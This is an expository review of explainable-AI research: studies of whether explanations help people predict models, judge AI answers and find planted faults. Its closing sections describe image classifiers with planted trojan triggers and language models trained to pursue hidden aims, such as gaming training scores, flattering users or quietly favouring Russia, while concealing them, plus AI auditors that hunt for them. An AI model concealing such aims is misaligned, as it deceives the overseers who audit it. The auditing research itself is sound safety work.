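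*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) added the missing baseline by also testing predictions without explanations. The participants were 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. They first saw a question and GPT-4's answer, predicted how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In a later phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation.

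| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The gain in accuracy was about 14 more right answers out of 700, which could easily be chance. Confidence rose much more. Language models that took the same test appeared to gain 15 to 30 points on average, but much of that gain came from declining to guess less often, because the researchers counted declining as an error.

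The result also depended on who or what wrote the follow-up questions. When language models wrote them freely, explanations made almost no difference. When the researchers wrote them by adding a relevant fact to the original question, explanations raised accuracy from 76% to 82%. The hardest questions changed an assumption, for example by asking what would be true if sea levels were much higher. Participants got 36% of these right without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

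Participants also wrote down how they made each prediction. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that the follow-up question involved. They could also mislead people. One participant changed a correct prediction to an incorrect one after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, because it led the participant to expect GPT-4 to class police work as dangerous.

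Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked participants to identify which steps in a model's reasoning influenced a later step. The researchers determined the correct answers by changing the text and measuring the effect. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions where people largely agreed, the majority answer was right only 42% of the time. Evidently, people can follow a model's reasoning without knowing which parts of it the model used.

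### What a right prediction shows

Someone who can predict a model's outputs on new cases has probably learned something about it, but that knowledge may be shallow. When Hong and Roth changed only a word in a question, such as "all" to "some", participants got 82% of predictions right before they saw an explanation. Many of them assumed that a similar question would get the same answer, which works well and requires no knowledge of how the model reached the first answer.

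A baseline without explanations controls for that shortcut, because people can use it in both conditions. But an explanation may provide a new shortcut by including facts about the subject that would help someone predict any competent model, and the baseline does not control for this.

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether explanations help predict a model's answers, using the language model GPT-5-mini in place of human participants. Three smaller models each answered a question about a Wikipedia passage and explained the answer. GPT-5-mini then predicted their answers to another question about the same passage, for 1,204 pairs of questions. Chain-of-thought reasoning raised the share of exactly right predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points. Naming the most influential sentence in the passage raised it by 10 to 17 points, and a rationale written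 after the answer raised it by 3 to 4 points. Naming the most influential word made almost no difference.

The researchers then had GPT-5-mini predict one model's answers from another model's reasoning. Reasoning from Llama, one of the three models, raised accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models' answers. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5-mini has to predict a model's answer about when an office was founded, and the reasoning practically gives the answer away by stating that the passage has no information about that office.

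There is better evidence that explanations can carry information about a particular model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 language models make decisions about short descriptions of people, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other language models predicted each model's decision about a second case that differed in at most two details. The explanations raised their accuracy by 4 to 11 points. To compare results with different baselines, the researchers divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

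NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

By this measure, the explanations produced 11% to 37% of the possible improvement in predictions. The same calculation gives about 5% for the human volunteers who predicted GPT-4's behavior, though they faced different questions. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models that made the same decision, which suggests that its explanations contained more than general facts about the subject.

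Even so, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but when the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. Explanations may also help less outside such clear-cut choices. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, and found that models' ordinary explanations did not improve predictions. Training the models to explain themselves helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

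The choice of test cases matters as much as the baseline. To test whether participants know that the classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them, researchers must ask them to predict its output for a husky on snow or a wolf on grass.

A poor score can also be misleading. Hase and Bansal's participants could not look back at the explained examples during the forward test, and some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. A hotel manager could keep the explanations open on her screen, so she might predict the classifier's output better than they did.

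## Do explanations help people judge when to accept an AI's answer?

Someone who can predict an AI's answer may still not know whether to accept it. To test whether explanations help, researchers give people a task along with an AI's suggested answers, some of them wrong, and count how often people answer correctly. In these experiments, explanations usually lead people to accept more of the AI's answers, often including wrong ones, and people are little or no more accurate than when they see the answers alone. People have done better with explanations they could check, and with simple signs that an answer might be wrong.

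### Why overall accuracy misleads

Suppose the hotel chain uses an AI to spot fake reviews. The AI calls each review "fake" or "genuine", and a member of staff accepts or rejects the verdict. With only two possible verdicts, rejecting a wrong one gives the right answer, so the staff's accuracy is

accuracy = p · a + (1 − p) · (1 − b)

Here p is the share of the AI's verdicts that are right, a is the share of right verdicts that staff accept, and b is the share of wrong verdicts that they accept. The table gives invented figures for three groups of staff.

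| | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Accuracy if the AI is right 80% of the time | Accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 50% | 66% | 60% |
| Persuasive explanation | 90% | 70% | 78% | 60% |
| Informative explanation | 90% | 30% | 86% | 80% |

The persuasive explanation makes staff 20 points more likely to accept a verdict, whether it is right or wrong. They are no better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, but their accuracy with the more accurate AI still rises by 12 points, because most of the extra verdicts they accept are right. In general, if the acceptance rates for right and wrong verdicts, a and b, both rise by d, staff accuracy changes by (2p − 1) · d, where p is the share of the AI's verdicts that are right. This is a gain whenever the AI is right more than half the time.

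Although the staff's accuracy rose from 66% to 78%, the hotel chain would do better still by using the AI without them, since it is right 80% of the time. The rise alone therefore doesn't show that the explanations improved the staff's judgement. Only the informative explanation leads to complementary performance, where people and the AI together do better than either alone. Ideally, this requires people to follow an AI recommendation if and only if it is correct (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024).

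*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that in many earlier studies that reported success, the AI alone was more accurate than people using its help. In one experiment with fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with an AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. The AI alone also did slightly better than people using its help in the nutrition experiments by Buçinca, Lin and colleagues.

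In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 people estimated house prices with an AI's help. One group also saw counterfactual explanations that gave ranges of values instead of single values. Their estimates were significantly closer to the true prices than those of people who saw no explanation, which the researchers interpret as better understanding of the model. But this group was no better at predicting the AI's estimates. In a later task, they also chose to rely on the AI more often, and participants generally made larger errors on their own than when they followed it. The group's estimates may therefore have improved only because the explanations persuaded people to follow an AI that was more accurate than they were.

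### A visible model and a missed mistake

Many researchers assume that people can use a model better if it is simple and they can see how it works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. With one exception, the predictions were the same in every version, so any differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

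In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve more. People with a model guessed its prediction for each apartment, saw the actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. A comparison group had no model.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw all the weights of the eight-feature model were worst, so showing people more of a complicated model made it harder for them to predict.

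On ordinary apartments, people followed the simple, visible model no more closely than the complex, hidden one. In both cases they would have been more accurate if they had copied the model exactly. They were more accurate than people without a model, but that is weak evidence that they judged well when to follow it.

The last apartment was an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment $700,000 higher than an otherwise identical one with a single bathroom. People who could see the model's weights gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't, even though the weights showed how much each bathroom added.

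The researchers repeated the experiment with 750 people and prices typical of the whole US, and got much the same results. In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they knew that there would be a model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved toward the model's prediction:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the person's first estimate, u₂ is the final one, and m is the model's prediction. A person who moves halfway to the model's prediction scores 0.5. Scores did not differ significantly between the simple, visible model and the complex, hidden one. This time, seeing the weights did not make people worse at correcting the model's price for the odd apartment.

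Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the strange layout, and that people who guessed the model's high price had then stuck too close to their guess. They tested the first idea in a fourth experiment with 800 people, who no longer had to guess the predictions. Half of them saw a message in red that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who didn't see the message, those shown the weights again stayed closer to the inflated price than those who weren't. People who saw the message moved further from the model's price, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference.

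The invented apartment had no true price, so the researchers had to assume that the model's price was too high. This seems reasonable, since few buyers would pay $700,000 for two extra bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment. A more serious limit is that all four experiments used lay people and very similar linear models. Still, the harm appeared in three of the four, and it matters for tests of simulatability because the people who could best predict the model were also among the least likely to correct it.

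### An AI no better than the person

Bansal and colleagues avoided the problem with overall accuracy by using AIs that were about as accurate as people. Crowd workers decided whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from a US law school admission test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right. In earlier trials, people working alone scored 85% to 87% on the reviews and 67% on the logic questions. Workers judging reviews earned a bonus for beating 90%, which they couldn't do by copying the AI.

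Each group had about 100 people. One group worked without the AI, another saw the AI's answer and its confidence, such as 62.7%, and the remaining groups also saw an explanation. The explanation was usually LIME's highlighted words for the reviews, and a short argument written by a person for the logic questions.

Every group that worked with an AI was more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not measurably improve accuracy further. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence. When the AI also highlighted the words that supported its answer, they were right 88% of the time. Scores varied so little within each group that the true benefit of highlighting was probably no more than about one percentage point.

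The effect of explanations showed up when the researchers analysed the AI's right and wrong answers separately. On the beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, people with explanations did better when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that most of the AI's mistakes there were obvious, so people learned to rely on it less.

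The confidence figure probably helped because it showed people where the AI was likely to be wrong. The AI made eight mistakes in each set of 50 reviews, and seven of them were among the 25 reviews it was less confident about. A person who accepted the AI's answers to the other 25 would get 24 right. If that person judged the 25 low-confidence reviews alone, with the usual 82% accuracy on beer reviews, the overall score would be 89%, the same as for the group that saw confidence figures. The workers surely did not follow this strategy exactly, and the low-confidence reviews may have been harder for people too.

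The researchers also adapted the explanations to the AI's confidence. When the AI was confident, people saw only the words that supported its answer. When it was unsure, they also saw the words that supported the alternative. People then agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, as intended, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. For the logic questions, which had four options, a person who doubted the AI's answer still had to find the right one. Replacing LIME's highlights with phrases chosen by one of the researchers did not significantly help either, so LIME's flaws are unlikely to be the whole reason that explanations added so little.

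### Right and wrong predictions that look alike

Explanations are attractive for image models because people can take in a heatmap at a glance. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of visual explanation in studies with 950 people in total. In one task, each person saw a bird photograph with an explanation of the model's prediction and said whether the prediction seemed correct. The researchers hid the species name so that people had to use the explanation.

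| Explanation | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM: heatmap made after the prediction | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet: heatmap that the model itself uses to predict | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet: parts of training photographs that match the bird | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree: a decision tree of such matches | 66.0% | 62.8% |

People accepted most of the wrong predictions with every explanation method. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as supporting what one already believes. But no group judged predictions without explanations. The researchers left out such a group because, with the species hidden, it would have had no basis for judging. Its answers would still have shown how often people say "correct" by default. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the acceptance was due to the explanations.

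The difference between the two columns is better evidence. It ranges from about 3 points for ProtoTree to 20 for ProtoPNet, so people could learn a little from the explanations about whether the AI's answer was correct.

In a harder task, people saw four possible predictions, each with an explanation, and picked the one they thought was correct. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM explanations, people picked correctly 71.2% of the time when the model's choice was right but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, so Grad-CAM gave little or no help when they needed to overrule the model.

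Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would switch to it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses.

### Pooled results

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. To compare results across tasks, researchers divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. An effect of 0.5 means that one group did better by half a standard deviation.

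Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) pooled results from nine articles in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Haag (2026) used 27 articles in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| | AI with explanations compared with no AI | AI with explanations compared with AI alone as the helper |
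|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

The first column includes the benefit of the AI's answers, so it isn't evidence that explanations help. The second column measures only what the explanations add, which is close to zero in both analyses. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 amounts to less than one point.

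Even that estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor random assignment or selective reporting. The effect was 0.28 in the high-risk studies, 0.11 in the middle group and 0.05 in the low-risk studies, where it was not statistically significant. Both meta-analyses also pooled overall accuracy, so if most of the AIs were right more than half the time, explanations that only made people trust the AI more would still have produced a small gain.

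Haag found no significant difference in how well feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples worked. The average effect could still hide real differences between tasks. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74.

Complementary performance, where people and an AI together do better than either alone, is a stricter test. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, some with explanations and some without. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (by an effect size of 0.64, Hedges' g), but worse than the better of the two alone (by 0.23). The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were more accurate than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was more accurate.

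One set of experiments that they describe shows the contrast well, because the AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks:

| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. This could explain why explanations rarely help people at tasks such as spotting fake reviews. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one probably also can't tell whether the words an explanation highlights are a good reason for calling it fake.

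They also found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AIs did together, and suggested that researchers may wish to give explanations less attention. Their evidence doesn't fully support that suggestion, because the experiments with and without explanations also differed in their tasks, AIs and participants. The two meta-analyses of explanations are a better test because they compared groups that did the same task, but they also found little benefit.

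*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to their work, argues that researchers should pay more attention to how people learn when they work with an AI. This is a reasonable objection to short experiments. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every answer whether they were right, and explanations still gave no benefit, but the review task took only about 13 minutes. An employee who used the same AI for months might learn which explanations to distrust.

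### Arguments for and against an answer

Language models can argue fluently for an answer, which may make their mistakes harder to reject. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high school graduates to judge DeepSeek R1's answers to hard maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The researchers chose problems that the participants could follow but probably not solve. Each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Because of this even split, an explanation that only made people more trusting could not raise their accuracy.

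Five groups of 25 people saw R1's answers. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four groups also saw one of the following: R1's reasoning text, a summary of it, a one-sided explanation that argued for the answer, or a two-sided explanation that argued for and against it. "False trust" is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Explanation rated helpful |
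|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | – |
| Reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 64.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 72.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, false trust was highest in the group that saw only the answers. This result doesn't support their conclusion that reasoning text and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", or the statement in their introduction that both significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. They acknowledge the result in a footnote and suggest that the answer-only group knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones. But they assigned people to groups at random, so the other groups should have known about as little. If the difference is real, the explanations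 reduced false trust.

The acceptance figures also suggest that the explanations were informative. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by 3.8. Reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and barely changed acceptance of wrong ones. Explanations that were merely persuasive should have raised both by similar amounts.

Two-sided explanations look best for catching mistakes, since people who saw them accepted the fewest wrong answers. According to the paper, this was the only format where people accepted more right answers and also rejected more wrong ones, but people who saw the summary did both too.

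All of these comparisons are uncertain because each acceptance figure comes from only about 100 judgements by 25 people. A gap of 7 points could easily be due to chance, and the main text reports no significance tests. The study is a good reason to test two-sided explanations on more people, but it doesn't establish that they work or that the other formats do harm.

The helpfulness ratings are easier to interpret. People rated whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They gave the highest ratings to the one-sided explanations, which a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote after R1 had answered. They gave the lowest to R1's own reasoning text, the only one of the four explanations that R1 produced while working out its answer.

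People also seem to have rated an explanation helpful when it convinced them. They accepted 86.7% of the answers when they rated R1's reasoning text helpful, and 35.6% when they rated it unhelpful. But their judgements were correct more often when they rated the text unhelpful (66.7%, compared with 55.8%). The researchers report that most of the answers with reasoning rated unhelpful were wrong, so people may have noticed real faults in the reasoning.

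### Explanations that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer, which would explain why most explanations fail to help. Their example is an AI that says whether there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws its path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. This is much quicker than solving the maze, and it can let the person and the AI together do better than either would alone (complementary performance), even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

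The drawn path doesn't have to be faithful to how the AI solved the maze. Even if the AI used an entirely different method, a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the maze has a solution. A list of the model's weights can be perfectly faithful and still leave people unable to tell whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld make this claim only about decisions on individual cases, and accept that faithful explanations may help developers find faults in a model.

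Even when people could confirm an AI's answer by checking its explanation, they can't always use the same check to show that the answer is wrong. If the AI's path through a maze crosses a wall, its explanation is wrong, but the maze may still have another way out.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanations let people check the AI's answers. All five results where people could check the answers showed complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three people also achieved it without explanations, when they saw just the AI's answers and confidence.

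This division may be less clear than it looks, because the results were already available when Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as checkable, and some of the decisions were close. For example, they counted written reasons for answers about long texts as checkable in one study, where people could interact with the AI, but not in another. There were also only five successes. A stronger test would have other people classify the explanations before anyone knew the results.

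The theory fits most of the experiments above. The weight of $350,000 per bathroom shows how a model arrived at a price, but not what the apartment is worth. People can't be sure from highlighted words in a beer review whether the reviewer liked the beer, and the quickest way to find out is to read the review. However, people also benefited from information that didn't let them verify an answer. The message about the unusual apartment and the AI's confidence in its answers only helped them judge when to be careful. So verification may explain when explanations help, but people can also achieve complementary performance without it.

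The results for the exam problems are harder to reconcile with Fok and Weld's account. The researchers tried to choose problems that participants could not check, yet every group that saw explanations was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the group that saw none. This may be chance, or participants may have been able to check a little, since someone who can't solve a physics problem may still notice a mistake in the algebra. Fok and Weld allow for such partial checking because they treat verification as a matter of degree.

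The best test of the theory with language models is *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Some answers were wrong, and the researchers varied whether each came with an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither.

Explanations increased people's reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Fok and Weld's theory predicts this, because a source lets people check the answer without depending on the AI's own argument. But people have to open a source to check it, and in an earlier study the researchers cite, participants rarely clicked on the links. Sources can also be irrelevant or invented.

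People relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. These contradictions occurred naturally in three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. Like a low confidence figure, a contradiction gives readers a reason to doubt an answer but doesn't prove it wrong. If a developer trained the AI to write more consistent explanations without making its answers more accurate, readers would lose this warning.

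## Do explanations help people find faults in a model?

A developer who checks a model's answers one at a time may never notice that it relies on the wrong things. To test whether explanations reveal such faults, researchers build a fault into a model and see who finds it. Explanations have helped some people in these experiments, but people often miss faults they have no reason to suspect, or notice something odd and approve the model anyway. In recent tests on language models, another AI usually looks for the fault. Tools for examining the model's inner workings have helped this AI find some planted faults and hindered it with others.

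### Planting a fault

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether marking the important words would help the hotel chain's staff find a fault in the review classifier. She adds "Sent from my phone" to every negative review in the training data and retrains the classifier, which learns to label almost any review with that phrase negative. She shows some participants the verdicts with the important words marked and others only the verdicts. Then she counts how many people in each group work out what is wrong.

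She also has to check that the classifier really learned the fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, use this score:

score = P[ f(x + s) = j | f(x) ≠ j ]

Here f is the model, s is the planted cue, j is the output that the cue should trigger, and x is an input without the cue. If the classifier labels 100 reviews positive and adding the phrase changes 90 of those labels to negative, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues call a model faulty if it scores above 0.85, and sound if it scores below 0.1 for every cue and output.

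As in the LIME study, testing whether participants reject a faulty classifier gives a firmer result than asking them to rate the explanation, because a participant who likes the explanation but approves the classifier still fails the test.

Researchers need to test people on sound models as well as faulty ones, because a participant who rejects every model will catch every fault. Suppose 80% of the people using one tool reject a faulty classifier and 70% reject a sound one, while with another tool the figures are 60% and 10%. The first tool has the higher detection rate, but people using the second are much better at telling the two classifiers apart. The husky and wolf experiment included only a bad classifier, so it could not measure how often people wrongly reject a sound one.

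### Quality control for a dog classifier

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% had some experience with machine learning. They saw photographs of dogs, the breeds a model predicted, and heatmaps of the pixels that mattered most to each prediction. They then rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

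One model was sound. Another had learned to recognise dog breeds by the background, because the researchers had put every Great Pyrenees in the training data on snow, every Chihuahua against blue sky, and so on. In the other three conditions, they trained a model on random labels, reset a model's last layer to random numbers, or showed the sound model breeds it had never learned.

Participants firmly rejected the models in those last three conditions, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. They didn't need a heatmap to see that. The background fault was a better test of the heatmaps, and the average scores depended on which kind people saw:

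| Heatmap method | Sound model | Model that relied on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With Integrated Gradients, people rated the faulty model slightly higher than the sound one. If the study had included only the faulty model, its score of about 3 would have looked like justified doubt.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people failed to identify defective models from the heatmaps and relied on the predicted labels instead. That conclusion seems too harsh on the other two methods. The researchers tested the faulty model on dogs with the matching backgrounds, so its labels were probably mostly right, yet people rated it at least 1.5 points below the sound model. Most of them said the heatmap had not highlighted what they expected. Some still recommended the model, however. No group judged it without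 heatmaps, so the study can't show how much of the doubt came from the odd backgrounds in the photographs.

### Faults that nobody mentions

The 2022 study added that missing group. Its 200 participants ranged from machine learning researchers to people who knew nothing about the subject. The researchers warned only some of them about possible spurious cues, which predict the label in the training data but have no real connection to it.

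Participants judged dog classifiers with one of three kinds of explanation or with predictions alone. SmoothGrad produces heatmaps, TCAV measures how strongly an output depends on a concept the user defines with example pictures, and influence functions rank the training examples by how much each affected the result. The table gives the median answers on the same kind of five-point scale.

| | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warned | Faulty, warned |
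|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw only predictions were inclined to recommend the faulty model, with or without the warning. Without a warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered the median rating to 3 (undecided). Only TCAV users who had been warned had a median below 3, which meant rejecting the model.

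Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations work only if the user already knows which cue to suspect, and then only with TCAV. But the warning lowered TCAV users' median ratings of both the faulty and the sound model by one point, so the gap stayed the same. The warning may have made them more suspicious in general instead of better at spotting the fault. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, however, and could hide a real improvement.

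Explanations will probably be less helpful when people don't already suspect the cue a model is relying on. Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer whose model detects arthritis in knee X-rays by using the hospital's tag in the corner of the image. A heatmap can highlight the tag only if she happens to look at an X-ray that has one, and TCAV can test for the tag only if she thinks to test for it.

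Heatmaps can also raise false alarms. On X-rays of hands, the researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. Heatmaps for the model that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method, but those for a sound model that ignored the tag still scored 0.46 to 0.61. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted would have weak grounds for concluding that the model relied on it. When the planted cue was a blurred background, the faulty model's heatmaps scored only 0.13 to 0.21, so they barely revealed the cue.

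*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more positively, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. Even if an explanation contains the necessary information, a person still has to notice it and act on it.

### Data scientists and their plots

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work, then built those problems into a study with eleven data scientists. The study used 1994 US census records and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000.

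Six participants used a generalised additive model, or GAM, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so anyone can plot the curves and read them. The other five used SHAP plots of a more complicated model. Everyone received a printed tutorial. Four of the problems were in the data:

| Planted problem | Found by |
|---|---|
| The researchers replaced the ages of 10% of high earners with the average, 38, so predicted income jumped at that age | 4 of 11 |
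| Education appeared twice, as two features, which divided its importance between them | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were in arbitrary bands, such as 30–60 and 60–90 | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer had three names, such as "Federal Employee" and "Federal Worker" | 1 of 11 |

Altogether, participants found these problems 11 times out of a possible 44, or 25%. They did much better on two other questions. Ten of the eleven recognised that a model trained on 1994 data might not suit the present, though they could have worked this out without a plot. Eight suggested improvements after looking at 20 cases the model had got wrong.

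The 25% detection rate may be higher than it would be in ordinary work, where nobody tells people where to look. The researchers asked directly about the relationship between age and income, for example, which pointed participants to the plot with the strange jump. The study also had no group working without the tools, so it doesn't show whether the plots raised or lowered the rate.

Kaur and colleagues found more direct evidence of overtrust. Few participants could accurately describe what the plots showed, even with the tutorial. Some were reassured because the tools were publicly available. In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, people leaned toward deploying a model even after they had noticed something suspicious about it. They did this even when the explanations they saw had been manipulated to make no sense, though more experienced data scientists did it less often.

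### Hidden triggers in image models

A heatmap explains how a model treated a picture the user already has, so it can miss faults that appear only with pictures nobody thought to collect. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested tools that instead generate or assemble pictures to push the model toward a chosen output. If the model wrongly calls anything with a fork in it a cicada, the pictures that most strongly produce "cicada" may look like forks.

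The researchers planted twelve such faults, called trojans, in an image classifier by altering a small share of its training pictures. Four were triggered by a small patch, such as a smiley emoji that made the classifier label a picture "bullfrog". Four were triggered by a visual style, such as the texture of elephant skin, and four by an ordinary object, such as a fork or a doughnut.

One thousand people took part, in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw pictures from a different tool, and the tenth saw pictures from all nine. For each trojan, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time.

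No single tool led people to the right trigger more than half the time. The group with all nine tools did best, though not by a statistically significant margin. Several tools clearly beat guessing overall, but none of them worked for the style triggers. These participants had an easier job than a real investigator, who would not know that there was a trigger and would have no list of eight candidates.

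Casper and colleagues also tried 16 heatmap methods on pictures with a patch trigger, this time scoring them by computer. Most did not reliably highlight the patch better than a simple program that outlines edges.

### Hidden aims in language models

The same design works for language models, but the fault may be an aim or a habit instead of a visual cue. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, trained a model to pursue high scores in training by illegitimate means and to hide this. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, report that four teams of people then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. This is encouraging because the teams had no list of options to choose from. But four teams are too few to show which of their tools mattered, and a team can't repeat the exercise once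 it knows the answer.

Researchers have therefore turned to AI auditors, which can start afresh as often as needed. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an AI agent the same model to investigate, with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. The agent found the objective in only 13% of runs, partly because it tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

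Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger test on 56 models. They gave each model one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained it not to disclose that behaviour. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses at the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if at least one guess was right.

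With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using any information from inside the model under investigation. A second language model wrote many varied openings, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text outside the usual chat format.

The interpretability tools, which read or alter a model's internal activity, did less well. One that pushed this activity toward honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%. It often made models report faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time investigating them.

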